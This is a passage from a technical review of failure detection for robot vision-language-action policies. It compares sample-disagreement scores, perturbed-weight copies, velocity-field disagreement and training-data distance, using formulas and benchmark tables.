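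A monitor can also miss a failed grasp because there is no new prediction to compare with the old one. *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026) shows a robot that executes 64 steps from a single chunk and keeps going after it fails to pick up a bowl, because the policy doesn't predict again until the chunk ends.

Detecting failures from any of the five mechanisms requires information beyond whether the predicted actions agree. The vision-language model in Sentinel and the feature distance in *VLA-FAIL* both provide some of this information. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty might also help, although those in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) ranked failures within a task only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.61.

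### Disagreement in episodes that succeed

Scores can also be high when nothing is wrong. Suppose the toy robot plans to pass on the right, and the right side then becomes blocked. A good policy switches all its samples from +1 to −1 and passes safely, which gives a squared MMD of 1.96. If a bad policy keeps all its samples at +1, it crashes with an MMD of zero. STAC gives the success a higher score than the failure, so any threshold that flags the crash also flags the safe pass.

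Something similar happens when a real robot recovers from a mistake. In another example from *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification*, a second network detects that the robot has not grasped the bowl, the program discards the rest of the plan, and the robot tries again and succeeds. The new plan has to conflict with the old one, which depended on the bowl being in the gripper. The paper does not compute a disagreement score for this episode, but many of the false alarms from denoising acceleration came in episodes with similar recoveries. Park and colleagues describe a brief hesitation followed by recovery as a typical example of the successful behaviour that most resembles failure.

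Contact with an object can have the same effect. *LM-X* (2026) describes a policy that estimates the uncertainty of its own actions. During a high-precision insertion, the monitor raised a warning that cleared once the tip was in place. To avoid a continuous alarm during such phases, *LM-X* bases its warnings on sudden increases in uncertainty, not on its level. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the policy's confidence fell below the alarm threshold during a grasp in an episode that succeeded. Neither paper measured disagreement between samples, but samples would probably also disagree when a policy is uncertain exactly how to make contact.

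Decision points, such as the choice between two moka pots in Ben-Ami and colleagues' tests, are the best-documented source of harmless disagreement.

Calibration has to raise the threshold to allow for all these moments, so more failures go undetected. The increase is largest when only a few of the recorded successes contain a recovery, because those few then determine the threshold for all the others. If the calibration set contains no recoveries, the threshold is lower and later recoveries are more likely to cause false alarms.

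### Is "erratic" just another name for what STAC detects?

Agia and colleagues define erratic failures and task progression failures as complements of each other, and their introduction describes task progression failures as undetectable by STAC. Taken literally, that description makes the division circular. STAC would by definition catch every erratic failure and no task progression failure, so we could learn nothing from its results about how well it works.

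The experiments avoid this circularity because the researchers grouped episodes by scene, not by whether STAC had raised an alarm. STAC could have done badly on the scenes they considered erratic, and it did catch 65% of the supposedly undetectable failures in Close Box. However, it is unclear how they decided which kind of failure a scene mainly produces. They describe typical behaviour in each task but report no labels for individual episodes.

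Without those labels, the 65% has at least two possible explanations. Many of the Close Box failures may have been erratic, since one change to the scene can produce both erratic and consistent failures. In that case, STAC's 44% would overstate how well it detects confident failures. Or STAC may also catch some consistent failures, for example because its running total keeps growing while an unsuccessful robot uses up its time. The boundary between the categories would then be less sharp than the definition suggests.

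On Push-T, STAC detected 95% of failures, even though the typical one, a block left on the target in the wrong orientation, looks like a confident failure if judged by its outcome. The policy may have kept changing its plan while the block was stuck, but we can't determine that from the block's final position.

Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their "two failure categories may not be exhaustive", and Agia repeats this in his dissertation. This seems to conflict with their definition, which makes one category the complement of the other, so that together they cover every failure. The most likely explanation is that a task progression failure requires the policy both to be consistent and to make no progress. A robot that steadily closes a box but damages a lid is consistent and makes progress, so its failure fits neither category.

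An independent test would need labels from people who watch the videos without seeing any scores, or from a simulator's record of positions and contacts. The labels should describe the cause of the failure separately from the behaviour, because after missing a grasp a robot can either continue smoothly with an empty gripper or make erratic new attempts. They should also include the time of the failure. A robot may act smoothly until it drops an object and erratically afterwards, in which case a late alarm detects only the consequences of the mistake. Park and colleagues compared their alarms with annotated failure times, so labelling these times is feasible. Successful episodes also need labels for decisions, contact and recovery, to explain the false alarms.

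Much of what a proper test would need already exists. *Spa-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, gives working definitions for several causes of failure. For example, "no action" means that the policy starts no task-directed movement when it should, and "premature release" includes dropping an object on the way. *Failing Forward* assigned each failure a main cause, an optional second cause and a short justification. Its counts also show how many episodes a proper test would need. Only 22 of its 424 failures involved the wrong object, and only one was a drop during transport. If a monitor caught 11 of the 22, the 95% confidence interval for its true-positive rate would run from 28% to 72%.

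No breakdown of this kind seems to have been published for a disagreement score. *Guardian* (2025) provides one for a vision-language model that detects failures in robot manipulation. The table gives the share of each failure type that the model detected during execution, with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

| Labelled failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| No progress | 96% |
| Imprecise grasp or push | 89% |
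| Gripper did not close | 86% |
| Wrong object | 85% |
| Wrong final state or placement | 61% |

A disagreement score is likely to miss several of the first four types, which supports Sentinel's combination of the two kinds of monitor. Wrong placements are hard for both to detect. The video looks almost right because the robot handles the correct object and completes the motion, and if the policy places the object confidently, its predictions also agree.

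## Disagreement between altered copies of the policy

When all of a policy's samples share the same error, comparing them with each other cannot reveal it, but comparing them with a slightly different policy might. If several networks fit the demonstrations equally well but output different actions for the current observation, the demonstrations do not determine the right action. The policy's action then depends partly on chance in training, even if its samples all agree.

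### Spread within a model and between models

Samples from one network show only the variety that this network has learned. In a familiar scene, most of that variety comes from the demonstrators and is therefore aleatoric. In an unfamiliar scene, the network extrapolates how widely the actions spread, and the spread may be wide or narrow. If it is wide, it captures some epistemic uncertainty, but only by chance.

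*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* shows that ACE does not reliably track how many demonstrations a policy has had for each task. When SmolVLA had been trained on demonstrations of only three of ten tasks, ACE ranked the tasks by number of demonstrations fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.64. After further training that included demonstrations of every task, the correlation fell to 0.21.

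The standard remedy is to compare several plausible models. Let θ stand for the weights of a network that training could plausibly have produced. The law of total variance splits the variance of an action A for the current observation into two parts:

Var(A) = mean over θ of Var(A | θ) + variance over θ of Mean(A | θ)

The first part is the spread within each model, which researchers usually interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the spread between the models' average actions, which they usually interpret as epistemic uncertainty. The values below are for the steering example with two equally plausible models.

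| One model's samples | The other model's samples | Variance within | Variance between |
|---|---|---|---|
| half at −1, half at +1 | half at −1, half at +1 | 1 | 0 |
| all at −1 | all at +1 | 0 | 1 |
| half at −1, half at +1 | all at +1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| half at −1, half at +1 | all at 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all at +1 | all at +1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a monitor that samples from only one of the models finds no spread, no matter how many samples it draws. In the fourth row, one model avoids the obstacle and the other drives into it, but the formula gives zero variance between them because their averages are the same. Only a comparison of the whole distributions would detect the difference. In the last row, both models agree, and both crash if the right side is blocked.

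The usual way to get several models is to train an ensemble of networks from scratch, but this takes too much compute for policies with billions of parameters. Three papers from 2026 explore alternatives that require less.

### Small random changes to the weights

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make altered copies of a finished policy without any training. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), has four steps:

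1. Before the episode, the program draws random changes for K − 1 copies of the policy. The change to a weight matrix with d_in inputs is ΔW = (σ/√d_in) · A · Bᵀ, where A and B are thin matrices of Gaussian random numbers with r columns each.
2. At every prediction, it runs the original and the altered copies on the same observation, starting from the same noise array.
3. It computes the variance of each number in the chunk across the K versions and averages these variances over the chunk.
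4. It averages the scores of the last five predictions and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold.

Lee and Har used K = 5 and r = 64. The change has a rank of at most 64 out of a possible 2,048, so the program needs to store only the two thin matrices. Each copy keeps its changes for the whole episode, which makes it behave like one consistent alternative policy. The robot executes only the original policy's actions. In π0.5, the changes affect the part of the network that processes the images and the instruction, not the part that generates actions.

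The copies share noise so that identical copies always produce the same action and the score is zero. With independent noise, even identical copies could disagree by chance.

PFD's score does not completely isolate the variance between models. Suppose one copy moves right for 50% of the noise arrays and another for 60%. Counting right as 1 and left as −1, their average actions are 0 and 0.2, so the variance between them is only 0.01. But if the copies pick opposite sides for one noise array in ten, the variance for those arrays is 1, and PFD's score averages 0.1. A harmless choice between two routes can therefore still raise the score if small changes to the weights alter which noise leads to which side.

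The main tests used π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered LIBERO tasks, with 12 test sets of 500 episodes each. One baseline was the variance of five chunks from the unaltered policy. It uses the same formula as PFD and differs only in varying the noise instead of the weights. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over four test sets for each kind of change.

| What changed | Variance of samples | ACE | PFD |
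|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of objects | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Surroundings | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Appearance of objects | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| All 12 sets | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

PFD beat the variance of samples on all 12 sets. More samples would probably not have raised the variance's AUROC to PFD's level, because going from two to five barely changed it, while PFD reached 0.85 with only one altered copy. PFD did better than ACE on six sets and worse on the other six. At a fixed threshold, PFD had an average balanced accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for both sampling scores. Lee and Har did not test STAC, and its original form would not have worked because π0.5 executed every chunk in full, which left no overlap between chunks.

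PFD needs no training, but choosing σ required labelled failures. Lee and Har picked the value with the best AUROC on standard LIBERO-10 tasks, which was σ = 0.6 for π0.5. For a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on a real arm, they used 20 successes and 10 failures to choose again and picked σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.3, the AUROC on the real arm was 0.40, worse than chance, so the simulation setting would probably have been useless there.

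The real-world task was to put a cup in a box. All the demonstrations used a green cup, and the 50 test episodes used a black one. RND, a novelty score, had the highest AUROC at 0.95. PFD had 0.86, sample variance 0.80 and ACE 0.72.

Lee and Har report no computing times. Samples from one policy can share the processing of the images and instruction, but each altered copy has to repeat it, so five versions should need about as much computation as five full predictions.

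### Two policies on one denoising path

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, train a second policy instead. They fine-tune the same pretrained policy twice on the same data, in a different random order each time, and compare the velocities that the two networks compute during denoising. Their score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), rests on a formula for the KL divergence between two flow-matching models:

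KL = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · mean of ‖v₁(x, s) − v₂(x, s)‖² ds

Here, x is a noisy chunk on the first model's denoising path. The formula compares whole distributions, so it would detect the difference in the fourth row of the steering table. Römer and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the information that an action carries about which model produced it. The average KL divergence over all pairs of models is an approximate upper bound on this uncertainty.

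For monitoring, they use a shortened version:

1. The acting policy denoises eight chunks, and the program keeps the noisy chunks at s = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.
2. The second policy computes its own velocity for each of these noisy chunks and the same observation.
3. The program squares the differences, weights them according to the formula, and adds them up.

This controls for noise more strictly than a shared starting array does, because the two networks receive the same noisy chunk at every step and their paths cannot diverge. For the two models that go right 50% and 60% of the time, the exact KL divergence is only 0.02. When a path is already heading right, both models predict that it will continue right.

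The late steps dominate the score. If one steering policy always chooses −1 and the other +1, their velocities differ by 2/(1 − s), and the four steps contribute 0.3, 1.5, 7.5 and 80. The last step alone makes up 90% of the total. This may explain why comparing the policies only at s = 0.8 cost so little accuracy on the real robot, where SmolVLA itself needed 170 milliseconds per chunk:

| Compared with | Denoising steps | Chunks | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
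|---|---|---|---|---|
| three more policies | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| one more policy | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| one more policy | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms |
| one more policy | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| a copy with random noise in its weights | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms |

The copy in the last row needs no extra training and resembles PFD. When the noise affected only the part of the network that generates actions, balanced accuracy was at most 0.62. Much of the useful disagreement therefore seems to come from altering the part that processes the scene and the instruction, which is also the part Lee and Har altered in π0.5. The 0.68 may be too high, because Römer and colleagues picked the noise levels from a grid of combinations and don't mention using separate episodes to pick them.

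The evaluation of VFD with one extra policy covered three settings: a small flow-matching policy on Push-T, SmolVLA on LIBERO-Plus, and SmolVLA on three real tasks with unfamiliar objects in the background. Averaged over the three settings, VFD had a balanced accuracy of 0.72, against 0.64 for logpZO, the best baseline, and 0.61 for ACE. On the real tasks, STAC and ACE were close to or below chance, at 0.54 and 0.43.

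The LIBERO-Plus results show what VFD gains and what it costs. The table gives balanced accuracy, with TPR and TNR in brackets.

| Disturbance | STAC | ACE | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 0.68 (0.72 / 0.63) | 0.73 (0.73 / 0.74) | 0.72 (0.90 / 0.54) |
| Robot starts elsewhere | 0.70 (0.68 / 0.73) | 0.76 (0.72 / 0.80) | 0.78 (0.91 / 0.65) |
| Sensor noise | 0.67 (0.63 / 0.71) | 0.74 (0.81 / 0.67) | 0.80 (0.94 / 0.66) |
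| New background | 0.68 (0.58 / 0.78) | 0.74 (0.76 / 0.73) | 0.77 (0.94 / 0.60) |
| New lighting | 0.69 (0.59 / 0.79) | 0.76 (0.84 / 0.68) | 0.80 (0.94 / 0.66) |

VFD caught at least 90% of the failures under each of these disturbances, but it also flagged between 34% and 46% of the successes. The thresholds were chosen to flag 10% of successes on undisturbed tasks. VFD's largest lead was on rearranged objects, where its balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for ACE and 0.70 for STAC.

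### Measuring the distance to the training data

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty* asks whether the second policy is necessary. Two policies tend to disagree where demonstrations are sparse, so a program could measure that sparsity directly. The paper does this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Among the functions that match the training data, predictions agree near the training observations and spread apart elsewhere. The variance of those predictions has a simple formula:

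u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z) · (K + λI)⁻¹ · k(Z, z)

Here z is the embedding of the current observation, Z the embeddings of the training observations, k a similarity function like the kernel in STAC, K the table of similarities among the training observations, and λ a small constant. With one training observation at distance d from z and a negligible λ, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²), where ℓ is the kernel's bandwidth. The score is 0 at d = 0, 0.63 at d = ℓ and 0.98 at d = 2ℓ.

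This score is a variance between models that are mathematical stand-ins, not alternative versions of the policy. Its formula doesn't include the actions, so it measures how unfamiliar an observation is to the policy's network.

During setup, the program passes the training observations through the policy once, stores their embeddings and factorises one matrix. After that, it only evaluates the formula for each new observation. One version, KV-CTX, uses the network's features for the images and instruction together with the robot's state, before any noise enters. Another, KV-DEC, uses features from the ninth of ten denoising steps and always starts from the same noise array.

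For SmolVLA, scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of GPU time with KV-CTX, 8.9 with KV-DEC and 38.8 with the full version of VFD, or about 0.1, 1.1 and 4.7 seconds per situation. VFD also needed its second policy, whose initial training took about four GPU-hours.

The first test checked whether each score was higher for tasks with lower success rates. The rank correlation was 0.77 for KV-CTX, 0.75 for both KV-DEC and VFD, and 0.43 for ACE. But counting the training demonstrations for each task did better than all of them, at 0.82, so a score can do well on these tasks just by reflecting which ones the policy was trained on. This weakens one of the main arguments for VFD, because Römer and colleagues had reported a similar lead for VFD over ACE, 0.71 to 0.31, as evidence that VFD measures epistemic uncertainty well.

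Standard LIBERO episodes are a poor test of how well a score computed before the robot moves predicts failures within a task. After ten rounds of extra training, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting situation, which no such score can predict. When the researchers deliberately disturbed the camera images, instructions or reported robot state, failures within a task became more predictable, with AUROCs of 0.79 for KV-DEC, 0.76 for KV-CTX and 0.75 for VFD. They did not include ACE in that test and never tested STAC.

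### When the original is sure

The formula A = c + b + ε from the previous section extends to several copies if each copy has its own systematic error b. Comparing the copies cancels the part of b they share and leaves the part that differs. The disagreement score therefore reveals a confident failure if the copies are confidently wrong in different ways, or if some are right. The score stays low if every copy learned the same mistake from the same demonstrations.

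Copies made in either way have a lot in common. Lee and Har start from one set of weights. Römer and colleagues use the same pretrained policy and the same data for both of their copies, although they found that the disagreement between even two such policies was enough to rank tasks by difficulty.

OpenVLA-OFT is the clearest example of a policy whose failures can be detected with altered copies but not with repeated samples, because it has no sampling randomness. PFD detected its failures on standard LIBERO-10 with an AUROC of 0.96, though Lee and Har chose σ on that benchmark. The result is weak evidence about flow-matching policies whose samples happen to agree, since OpenVLA-OFT's samples are identical because of how it generates actions, not because it has learned to be certain.

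For those policies, comparing VFD with ACE under sensor noise is more informative. Both flagged about a third of the successes, but VFD caught 94% of the failures and ACE caught 81%. In at least 13% of the failures, therefore, VFD raised an alarm and ACE did not. On Push-T, VFD caught 38% and ACE 23%, again with similar false-alarm rates. Some of the failures that only VFD caught may be confident failures. In others, the samples may have disagreed about something that ACE ignores, such as when to close the gripper.

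One of Lee and Har's examples looks like a confident failure. The plate had moved, but the robot put the bowl down where the plate had been. PFD's score passed the threshold before the mistake was complete. Lee and Har do not report the sample variance for that episode, but the samples may well have disagreed too, since sample variance was nearly as good as PFD on that test set, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.96.

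Sampling scores did no better than chance on another set, in which the objects from LIBERO-Object had moved. The variance of samples had an AUROC of 0.48 and ACE had 0.43, while PFD had 0.64. Perhaps the policy consistently reached for the old positions and some of the altered copies did not. But 0.64 is still weak, and it suggests that in many of these failures the copies disagreed no more than in successful episodes.

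Push-T may show the effect of shared errors more directly. The small policies there learned from only 50 demonstrations and failed in 80% of episodes under familiar conditions. VFD missed 62% of those failures, perhaps because two policies that learned equally badly from the same demonstrations could easily make the same mistakes. A strict threshold would also explain some of the misses, since VFD flagged only 11% of the successes.

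The disturbances tested in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty* roughly indicate which unfamiliar situations make two policies disagree before the robot moves. VFD detected instructions that named objects missing from the scene with an AUROC of 0.97, but its AUROC was only 0.69 when the target object had moved by 10 cm and 0.62 when the robot's reported hand position was off by 3 cm. KV-CTX was at chance on the false hand position. A moved target is a likely cause of confident failures, as in Cover Object.

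Failure detection remains largely untested on misread instructions. SmolVLA succeeded in only 6% of LIBERO-Plus episodes with altered instructions, too few for Römer and colleagues to include these episodes in the failure-detection test. In a separate test with reworded instructions, VFD rose more steadily than the other scores as the success rate fell. This shows that VFD is sensitive to unfamiliar wording, but not whether it would detect a policy that picks the wrong object after a familiar instruction.

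None of the three papers sorts its results by type of failure. Lee and Har group episodes by what changed in the scene, as do Römer and colleagues, and this may mix erratic and confident failures. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty* states that it did not test whether its scores give a warning before a failure. A first direct test would not need new robot experiments, because both failure-detection teams scored the same episodes with several methods. They could select the failures in which the sampling scores stayed below their thresholds and count how many of those PFD or VFD flagged.
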